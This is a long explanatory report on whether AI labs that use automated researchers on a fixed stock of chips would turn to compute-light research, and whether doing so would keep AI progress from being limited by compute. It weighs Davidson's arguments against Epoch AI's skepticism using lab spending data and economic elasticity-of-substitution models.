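# Would automated AI researchers turn to research that needs little compute?

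## What AI labs spend their compute on, and what counts as compute-light research

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models and improve them through research, which needs both labor and compute. Labor is the work people do to choose questions, write code, run experiments and read the results. Compute is time on the specialized chips that train and run the models. AI systems have begun to do some of the labor, and the leading labs hope to build an automated researcher, an AI system that does the whole job of a human AI researcher.

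Once one automated researcher exists, a lab can run many copies of it, but more chips have to be manufactured. The lab would probably have abundant research labor for each unit of chip time it can spare for experiments. Some people think it could get around this compute shortage by shifting its effort to research that needs few large training runs.

That idea raises the questions of whether a lab with very many AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would shift its effort to compute-light research, and whether the shift would keep its models improving. The answers can differ, since a lab may make the shift because it has no better option and still slow down. Some expect the shift to stop compute from limiting progress, some expect compute to limit progress whatever the lab works on, and others expect one jump in capabilities followed by a stall.

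### Where the chip time goes

The best-known use of a lab's chips is the final training run, which produces a released model. Before that run, labs use experiment compute for trial runs at various sizes, rehearsals of the final run, and whole models that they never release. Labs also use existing models to serve customers and to write synthetic data, meaning text or worked problems on which a later model will train. They now also run AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to do research work for their staff. Running a trained model, whether to serve customers or to do research, takes inference compute.

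The split of compute between research and serving customers changes from year to year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

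AI labs use only a small part of their R&D compute for final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
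| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies rarely disclose this split, so each share is an estimate with two parts, one of which is total spending. Denain and Wu took MiniMax's and Z.ai's totals from their pre-listing filings. OpenAI's total is less certain because it comes from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, when fourth-quarter spending was still a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter being the 2024 share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute for 2024. It added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

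For the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu started from estimates of how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) each released model took to train, and converted them to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. At 25 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu varied utilization and price over plausible ranges in 50,000 simulated draws. They matched each spending period to the models the company released about a quarter later, because the spending comes before the release.

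Epoch AI used a different method for GPT-4.5, the biggest OpenAI run in the sample, because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of FLOP. It multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give about $130 million and the high values about $1.2 billion, which is still under a quarter of $5 billion. The MiniMax share is less certain, because much of it rests on a guess about one video model. Without that model family, the share falls to about 12 percent.

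The figures also measure spending, which is an imperfect guide to computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations, and the final run's share of computation is probably higher than its share of spending. Three companies are also a small sample, but the pattern holds across a thirtyfold difference in budget, and later evidence fits it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

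So if a lab cannot get more chips, the shortage mainly limits the work it does before the final run. Halving OpenAI's 2024 spending on this preparatory work would have freed more than $2 billion, over four times what the company spent on final runs. Savings of this size make compute-light research look attractive.

Running AI researchers also takes chip time. In mid-August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The organization ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. By November the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. This inference presumably costs OpenAI less than the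 list price. The growth in use, which Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, matters more than the level. No lab with a fixed stock of chips could keep up that pace for long without taking chips from experiments or customers.

Labs can move chips between uses quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The chips allotted to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Researchers switched models, but there is no sign that they switched to research that needs less compute, so the episode is only weak evidence about what a lab short of compute would do.

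### Compute-light directions and compute-saving results

A line of research is a compute-light direction if it uses little experiment compute per unit of research labor, regardless of the program's size. Suppose a team of ten uses 1,000 chip-hours a day on trial runs and a team of two uses 5,000. The team of ten uses 100 chip-hours per researcher per day and the team of two uses 2,500, so only the team of ten is doing compute-light work.

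Company accounts show a lab's average spending on compute relative to staff across all its research. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, MiniMax spent about $3 on R&D compute for each dollar of staff cost in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about $2.50 in the first half of that year. Anthropic's ratio for 2025 was at least 1.4, and could be higher because its staff figure includes other expenses. These ratios are only rough estimates of how labs divide research spending between compute and labor, since R&D compute includes final training runs and staff costs include people who do no research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, urge companies to track how they distribute compute and what share of R&D spending goes to capital rather than labor, which would give outsiders better data.

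A compute-saving result reduces the compute needed to train or run models, regardless of how much compute the research used. It is easily confused with compute-light research, which uses little compute itself. For example, a new model architecture, the basic layout of a neural network, might halve the compute needed to run a model. But to find it, a lab may have had to train dozens of candidates at several sizes and then confirm the winner with a large run.

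A method can also take little compute to discover but a lot to use. With a few small tests, a team might discover that a model solves more problems when it makes a hundred attempts at each and keeps the best, but using that method takes about a hundred times as much compute as making a single attempt. A lab short of chips has reason to consider both amounts.

Some research has both compute-light and compute-heavy parts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. Building the environments is mostly labor, and AI can do much of it. Training a model on all of them and learning which ones helped takes more compute.

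The labor of automated researchers is itself inference compute. Research that needs very few trial runs but a great deal of AI reading, coding and reasoning still counts as compute-light, because the term refers to the ratio of experiments to labor. But that labor draws on the same chips as the experiments, so compute-light research can still use a lot of compute in total.

Data curation and post-training are two of the four directions most often suggested as compute-light research. Data curation means choosing, cleaning, mixing and generating a model's training data. Much of the effort goes into judging and filtering examples, which AI systems can do in bulk. Post-training is the further training that turns a model into a useful assistant or problem-solver after pretraining, its first and largest stage of training. Each trial starts from a finished base model, so researchers need not repeat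 pretraining, the most familiar large use of compute.

Inference-time methods improve what a trained model does without changing the model itself. They include better prompts, longer reasoning, several attempts at a problem, and software that lets the model use tools. Testing them takes inference compute but no training run. Interpretability-guided design uses what researchers learn about what happens inside a trained model to choose changes to the next one. Researchers hope this understanding can replace some of the trial and error that now uses so much experiment compute.

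### The software-only intelligence explosion

All four directions are ways of improving AI software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, uses "software" broadly to mean everything that makes AI better apart from the hardware. Its "software intelligence explosion" is what this report calls a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps speeding up because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

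Better AI does more and better research, which produces better software, which in turn makes AI better. But researchers make the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more effort. Progress speeds up only if this feedback loop outweighs the diminishing returns.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: more capable AI gives more research labor, more labor gives more total research effort, and more effort gives more capable AI. Compute-light research bears mostly on the link from labor to effort. Extra researchers mostly wait for chips if every useful idea needs a big experiment, but they add fully to total effort if plenty of useful ideas need only small ones. Forethought names two compute obstacles, the limit on experiments and the months that training each new generation of model may take, and thinks both have plausible workarounds.

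There are two reasons to analyze a fixed stock of chips even though the real stock is growing fast. OpenAI's computing power rose about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Forethought does not expect hardware to stay fixed. First, when chips and software improve together, it is hard to tell which is driving progress, so holding the chips fixed isolates what research can do alone. Second, if software progress became very fast, the stock of chips would look nearly constant while it happened, since even a stock that quadruples every year grows only about 1.4-fold in three months.

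The stakes also differ. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible often argue that hardware would prevent one, because chip factories take time to build and run. If software alone can sustain the acceleration, that limit no longer applies, and Forethought warns that dangerous capabilities could then arrive before the world is ready for them. Most proposals for governing AI also rely on hardware, for instance by tracking chips or requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Such rules would be much less effective for a lab whose models improved quickly on the chips it already had.

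By late 2026, AI labs had automated some of their research but not all of it. In September OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it set March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher. Udinmwen reports that in November OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed three quarters of complex inference coding tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, found steep gains on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed to be useful. METR also studied Anthropic from inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR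 found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the speed-up (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But Anthropic was adding chips in 2026, so the doubling does not measure what a lab could do with a fixed stock.

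## The case that labs would switch and compute would stop limiting progress

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives seven replies to the objection that scarce compute would stop a software-only intelligence explosion. They run roughly from least to most important, and the last is that a lab could improve AI by routes that avoid compute-heavy experiments. Davidson thinks a fixed stock of chips may not limit the speed of AI progress at all. If it does, he finds it implausible that the limit is less than ten times today's pace.

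### One route may be enough

The objection usually relies on a formula that economists use for whole economies, in which labor and capital combine to produce one output. When the two are poor substitutes for each other, the scarcer one limits output, as in a factory that hires ten times the workers but buys no new machines. Davidson calls this a "weakest link" view and proposes a "strongest link" view of AI research instead. On that view, there are several routes to superintelligence, AI far more capable than human experts, and a lab needs only one of them to work. It might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work), or set up a data flywheel, in which a model helps produce the data that trains a better one.

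Suppose that, with unlimited labor and fixed chips, research on new architectures could go at most 3 times as fast as today and work on scaffolding 50 times as fast. If better AI requires both, progress can speed up only about threefold. If either is enough, it can speed up as much as 50 times. To rebut Davidson, critics therefore have to show that chips limit every route that could lead far enough by itself. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden name post-training as a candidate. They judge that experiments hold it back much less than pretraining, but they don't measure the difference.

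The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is below 1 and one input is fixed, adding more of the other raises output only up to a ceiling. There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more. The estimates for the wider economy that Davidson cites correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, and his own guess for AI research is between 0.83 and 1. He thinks each route to better AI has its own σ, and he expects labs to eventually use the route with the highest σ.

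Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that each experiment can come to need less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips with equally capable models. A critic could reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, such as those that use at least 1 percent of a lab's compute, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer such experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is good evidence that the number of near-frontier experiments does not strictly limit progress. It is weaker evidence about a lab with a fixed supply of chips, because researchers could run more and more small experiments throughout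 those ten years.

Researchers' own guesses also support Davidson's view. Forethought reports that AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, estimated that they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If they are right, ten researchers sharing the chips that one uses now would together get about six times as much done, minus whatever they lost by duplicating each other's work. But most of them had probably never worked with so little compute, and nobody has tested their guesses with an experiment.

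### How producers adapt to the inputs they have

Davidson takes his reason for expecting a lab to find the favorable route from the economist Charles Jones. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, tried to reconcile facts that seemed to conflict. Income per person in the United States had grown at a steady rate for about 125 years, while computers and other equipment kept getting cheaper. Under standard growth theory, both can happen only if σ between capital and labor equals 1. But most estimates put σ below 1, and a σ of 1 would keep the share of income that goes to owners of capital constant. In American agriculture, that share rose from about 25 percent to more than 40 percent between 1960 and 1996.

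Jones's answer is that σ is low in the short run and equals 1 in the long run. He treats a production technique as an idea, a kind of recipe for a certain amount of capital per worker. In his simplest version, technique *i* works as follows:

output per worker = yᵢ × min(k ÷ kᵢ, 1)

k is the capital each worker has, kᵢ is the capital per worker that the technique calls for, and yᵢ is the most a worker can produce with the technique. Capital beyond kᵢ adds nothing, and workers with less than kᵢ produce proportionally less. For a firm that knows only this technique, capital and labor are complements. But over time, people discover techniques that suit other mixes of capital and labor, and the firm can switch to them.

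What the firm can do in the long run depends on which techniques exist to be found. Jones assumes that two features of each new technique, how much it gets from a worker and how much it gets from a unit of capital, vary independently and follow Pareto distributions. In a Pareto distribution, a new record has the same chance of beating the old one by more than 5 percent however high the old record was. Under that assumption the best known techniques together behave like a single formula with σ equal to 1:

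output = constant × capital^η × labor^(1−η)

In one of Jones's simulations, η is one third. Suppose experiment compute is the capital and research work is the labor. With its chips fixed, a lab would then get about 4.6 times the output from ten times the labor, and 100 times the output from 1,000 times the labor. A lab that could use only the technique suited to its old mix of compute and labor would get nothing from the extra labor. The economic argument that switching would stop compute from capping progress rests mainly on this difference.

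Jones inferred a long-run σ of 1 from a century of steady growth, rather than measuring it, and then showed which assumptions would produce it. Davidson also says that longer-run estimates of σ tend to be higher, but Jones notes that estimates close to 1 typically come from studies that ignore technological change, an omission that pushes estimates toward 1. Jones's evidence concerns countries and industries over decades, mostly as capital per worker was growing. In a lab with very many AI researchers, compute per researcher would fall, perhaps by a factor of thousands, in a much shorter time. Davidson criticizes skeptics for stretching estimates of σ far beyond the data behind them, which often cover only a twofold change in the ratio of labor to capital, but his use of Jones does the same.

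### Finding the new technique

In Jones's model, finding new techniques takes no labor or capital, and in his main simulation their number grows by 10 percent a year. But an AI lab would have to use its scarce chips to find and test research methods that need little compute.

Jones's formulas also imply that techniques for extreme mixes of capital and labor are rare. In the simulation with η equal to one third, about 200 of the 300 known techniques can put every worker to full use when each has one unit of capital. With a tenth of a unit each, only about 2 can. With a hundredth, the economy would need to know about 15,000 techniques to expect even one that could. So a lab whose labor grew a thousandfold could rely on the long-run formula only after a very large search, although it would also have a very large number of researchers to do it.

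Davidson thinks AI labs differ from factories most in how fast they can change. He argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize AI research around abundant labor in "days or weeks", so any short run with a low σ would be too brief to notice. His argument has some merit. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2015), in *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share*, trace the low short-run σ to the costs of changing technology. A factory that changes its methods may have to replace its machines, while an AI lab can run new programs on the chips it has.

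But running new programs is much easier than inventing a new way to do research. Faster thinking shortens the time it takes to propose a new technique and write the code for it, but a training run on a given number of chips takes just as long. If a lab needs a three-week run to find out whether a small-scale shortcut can be trusted, it has to wait three weeks, and it may need several such runs in sequence. Labs could therefore plausibly improve prompts, clean up code or start canceling weak experiments early within days or weeks, but they are much less likely to change how they train their models that quickly.

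Davidson also mentions a thought experiment, which he credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, illustrating how labor could in principle replace compute completely. Unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running an experiment. On a fixed stock of chips, this would take more compute than the experiment itself, because an AI model uses far more chip time to reason through a sum than a chip needs to calculate it. Davidson grants that the idea is not feasible in practice.

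### Research that follows scarcity

Jones explains how producers could adapt once they have suitable techniques. Economists who study directed technical change ask why people would look for those techniques. Hicks (1932), in *The Theory of Wages*, argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, people have a reason to invent ways to use less of it. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, distinguished a price effect, which encourages innovation aimed at scarce inputs, from a market size effect, which encourages innovation that favors abundant ones. Acemoglu uses these effects to explain why the large wage rises in continental Europe in the 1970s may have led to technology that favored capital.

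The price effect would push a lab with many AI researchers and little compute toward results that save compute, and the market size effect would push it toward research methods that can use thousands of AI researchers. The strength of both effects depends on σ, which the two sides disagree about. Unlike a firm with expensive workers and cheap machines, the lab runs its AI researchers and its experiments on the same chips, so research labor becomes cheap for it only as each chip-hour of inference produces more useful research.

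Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply directed technical change to the methods that labs have already found. There is evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. To show why that would matter, they write down an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 then leaves C at 10,000, because the lab lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. In that case, automated researchers could improve algorithms enormously, and a lab with a fixed supply of chips would see little benefit.

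But labs may have found methods that favor large runs because they were planning large runs. A lab that expected to have ten times as many chips in two years had little reason to look for methods that would be useful only if it didn't get them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab facing a long-term compute shortage, or an AI system improving itself on fixed compute, might develop algorithms that make increasingly good use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. They think rapid self-improvement may still be feasible with limited compute, but only if research changes direction in this way.

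This is the most useful addition to Davidson's argument because it explains why the historical record might make compute look more necessary than it is. But it is untested. Leading labs were scaling up throughout the period the evidence covers, so the record fits two explanations equally well: good methods inherently need scale, or nobody at those labs looked hard for methods that don't. Cunningham and colleagues leave directed technical change out of their main model and list it as future work.

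Forethought was more cautious when it estimated how fast software could improve on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden use r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. They reduced their estimate of r from about 3 to about 1.7 because researchers may have been collecting easy gains each time bigger hardware arrived, which would stop with a fixed stock of chips. They based the size of the cut on two estimates of how fast training efficiency improved for image-recognition models. Efficiency doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of capability, and every 9 months by Epoch AI's estimate. An r of 1.7 is still enough for progress to speed up, but the cut removes almost half of the estimated return, and better methods for small runs would have to make up the difference.

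### Routes that need one another

A lab needs only one successful route if that route can carry progress alone. Cunningham and colleagues work out what happens if it cannot. Suppose a model depends on two algorithms, both necessary, and the compute that each one uses adds up. Overall efficiency A then follows from the efficiency of each part:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two parts of a process each use 50 units of compute and AI researchers make the second part 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency has almost doubled, and further work on the second part can't raise it past that limit of double. Progress in this weakest-link process then stalls until somebody improves the first part, even though the second part on its own seemed to offer unlimited gains.

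Some of Davidson's routes fit this description better than others. New reinforcement learning environments help only once a lab trains a model on them, and if the best post-training results need a better base model, the lab still has to wait for pretraining. Scaffolding fits better because it needs no training run, though what it can achieve may depend on how capable the underlying model is. The more the routes depend on one another, the more chips a lab would have to keep on the compute-heavy ones.

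Davidson did not examine these dependencies in his note. He wrote that different sources of progress have different values of σ and that labs will use the most favorable source. That follows if labs can substitute one source for another, but if progress requires all of them, the least favorable one matters most.

### What Davidson's odds are odds of

Davidson gives a "very tentative" 10 to 40 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. Here he defines such an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude (100,000-fold) in effective training compute in less than a year, without new hardware, so the whole increase would have to come from software. Effective training compute is the amount of compute used to train a model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It has recently grown about tenfold a year from hardware and software together,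 so the explosion would fit roughly five years of overall AI progress into one.

This definition is demanding. A lab that switched to compute-light research and achieved a thousandfold gain in a year would not meet it, even though the lab would have made about three years of progress without buying more chips. The odds also don't measure how likely a lab is to switch, which Davidson treats as a natural response to abundant labor, or how likely it is that compute never limits progress. He expects that bottlenecks probably would not stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress.

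A few months later, Davidson and Houlden of Forethought gave odds that look much higher. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20 percent. Those figures assume that AI has already fully automated AI research and that people do not slow it down. They also come from a model in which σ equals 1, so unlike the estimate of 10 to 40 percent, they leave out the possibility that fixed compute puts a hard ceiling on progress.

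## The case that scarce compute would still limit progress

Davidson and Houlden's higher odds hold only if σ is 1, and several writers at Epoch AI doubt that it is. Researchers can rarely work out from theory whether a change to a model will help, so they have to train or run a model to find out, and that takes chips. A lab with very many automated researchers would have far more ideas to test but no more chips to test them on. It could make its experiments less wasteful, but those savings would be limited. Each new gain would also take more experiments than the last, so progress would slow.

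The main evidence in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, from early 2025, is that among the kinds of software Epoch AI has compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it can't show whether extra labor could replace them. Better programming tools had also automated much of researchers' coding without dramatically speeding up their research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up has since weakened that point somewhat. Epoch AI calls its evidence low-quality, but still thinks people should treat a software-only intelligence explosion as unlikely by default.

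### The ceiling

Economists would express this argument with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the speed of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor. Each is measured as a multiple of today's level, so all three now equal 1. α, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute relative to labor. ρ determines how easily compute and labor can replace each other, and σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). The two inputs are complements if ρ is below 0.

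Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. At a ρ of −1, for example, a thousandfold increase in labor takes L^ρ from 1 to 0.001. The labor term eventually drops out of the brackets, which leaves:

highest possible Y = α^(1/ρ) × K

With α at 0.5 and K at 1, a ρ of −0.2 limits progress to 0.5^(−5), or 32, times today's speed, however many researchers the lab runs. Davidson uses these ceilings to present the skeptics' case. The same formula also gives the speed of progress for any finite number of researchers.

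| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

Davidson's guess for σ corresponds to a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the exact value within that range matters little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, though, a lab with 1,000 times the labor already goes only a third as fast with a ρ of −0.2 as with a ρ of 0.

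The ceilings also depend heavily on α, which Davidson assumes is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm minimizes its costs, the effect of a small increase in an input matches that input's share of spending, so α is compute's current share of research spending. MiniMax's three-to-one ratio of R&D compute to staff costs would put α near 0.75 and lower the ceiling at a ρ of −0.4 from 6 to 2, though the ratio probably overstates the weight of experiments. But experiments can dominate the cost even in post-training, which people often call compute-light. In an automated post-training campaign described in *Athanor* (2026), chip time cost $10,800 out of about $11,800, and the AI agents' inference made up the remaining 9 percent.

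A lab that moves to compute-light research is in effect looking for methods with a smaller α, a higher ρ or both. If it found methods that worked as well as today's but had an α of 0.25, its ceiling at a ρ of −0.4 would be 32 instead of 6.

### A number from manufacturing

The ρ of about −0.4 comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that σ between capital and labor in US manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI wrote that this value alone would make a software-only explosion end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

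Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI reached that conclusion, since a ceiling of 6 limits the speed of progress, and a lab could still go a long way at six times today's pace. Diminishing returns may explain it. If the same research effort improved algorithms half as fast each time they became twice as good, a lab that started at six times today's pace would be back at today's pace once its algorithms were six times as good. If returns diminished more slowly, with each doubling cutting the rate by only 29 percent, the lab would not be back at today's pace until its algorithms were 36 times as good.

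The manufacturing figure is a very poor estimate for AI research. Davidson points out that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and has much less to gain from optimizing every step. Epoch AI also offered the figure only as an example, because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. But economists often find, as in this example, that labor and capital are complements, so anyone who assumes that σ is 1 or more in AI research needs a reason.

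### Four labs and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of AI labs. They collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to labor, a lab that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. They therefore estimated:

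ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If a lab uses 2 percent more compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, σ is about 2.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The raw-compute model gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. If that estimate is right, compute and labor are strong substitutes, and scarce compute would not put a ceiling on progress.

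But researchers may need experiments close in size to the models they are trying to improve, and those models grew enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore built a frontier-experiments model, which replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If a lab can rely on experiments a thousandth the size of its largest model, x is 1,000. Although chips got cheaper, frontier models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as firms do when they can't replace an input that is becoming more expensive. This model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra labor achieves nothing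 without more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are weak, and the data on research compute are the weakest. A press report implied that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed much. The problem is worst for the frontier-experiments model, because a fixed ratio means that every lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of that model's equation, so the very close fit to the data is only weak evidence for the model.

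The staff numbers also don't separate researchers from other employees. Company accounts gave wages for only some labs and years, so Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job postings, salary websites and news stories. They also had to guess which chips each lab was using.

The paper also tests both models on parts of the data and with different assumptions. In the frontier-experiments model, σ stayed near or below 0 every time. In the raw-compute model, σ was less stable, at 1.49 on data from 2020 onward and 0.89 when the price of compute was calculated differently. The paper calls these results qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 would make the inputs weak complements, although the margin of error includes 1. With α at 0.5, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's speed, which would still leave a lab a lot of room to speed up.

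*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with Cunningham, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. The disagreement between the two models is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that a software-only explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow this way, but that nobody yet knows whether they must. An Epoch AI guest post, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, gives some reason to think they must, since the largest past advances in algorithms took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

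In the frontier-experiments model, the best hope for a lab with a fixed stock of chips is to raise x, which Whitfill and Wu treat as constant. If the lab learned to rely on runs a tenth as large, it could do ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson's most important reply is that a lab needs only one route to better AI, but he also objects to the estimates of σ. He is right that skeptics extrapolate these estimates far beyond the data, but this favors neither side, because real returns to labor could flatten either sooner or later than the CES formula predicts. Whitfill and Wu's data don't solve this problem, because compute per employee mostly rose in them.

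Davidson also objects that the estimates cover the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence. If that guess is right, a lab could reach the maximum speedup for a ρ of −0.4 just by raising all its researchers to the level of its best one. Better-than-human researchers would then add nothing, which is hard to believe.

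There is now better evidence that good judgment saves compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, with a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for each attempt. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same AI agent always wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the leading models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months.

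Halving the compute a researcher needs for a given result has the same effect as doubling K, and the ceiling rises in proportion to K. So smarter researchers could raise the ceiling as well as approach it faster. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback that fit on one chip, so their result may not apply to frontier research. The models' final scores, which don't account for how much compute they used, also improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no acceleration.

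The savings from cutting waste are also limited. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents doing research used only 52 percent of their chip time for work needed to reach the answer. Another 22 percent went to unnecessary work, and the chips sat idle for the other 26 percent. The paper's software for managing the agents removed more than 80 percent of this extra time. But even an agent that wasted nothing would get less than twice as much useful work from the same chips.

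Davidson's point that better algorithms let experiments use less compute is harder to assess, because it holds in only one of Whitfill and Wu's models. If experiments have to scale up with the best AI model, the savings cancel out, because the same algorithms also let the lab train a better model on its chips.

Davidson's most direct argument is that the ceilings are implausibly low. He puts the ceiling at a minimum of ten times today's pace, which would rule out a ρ below about −0.3. He bases this on his own reasoning and on discussions with AI researchers about what a lab could do with unlimited labor, such as stopping weak experiments early and optimizing every part of its software. These are judgments about a situation nobody has observed, and Davidson accepts that a skeptic could say the ceiling really is low.

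### Experiments on compute budgets

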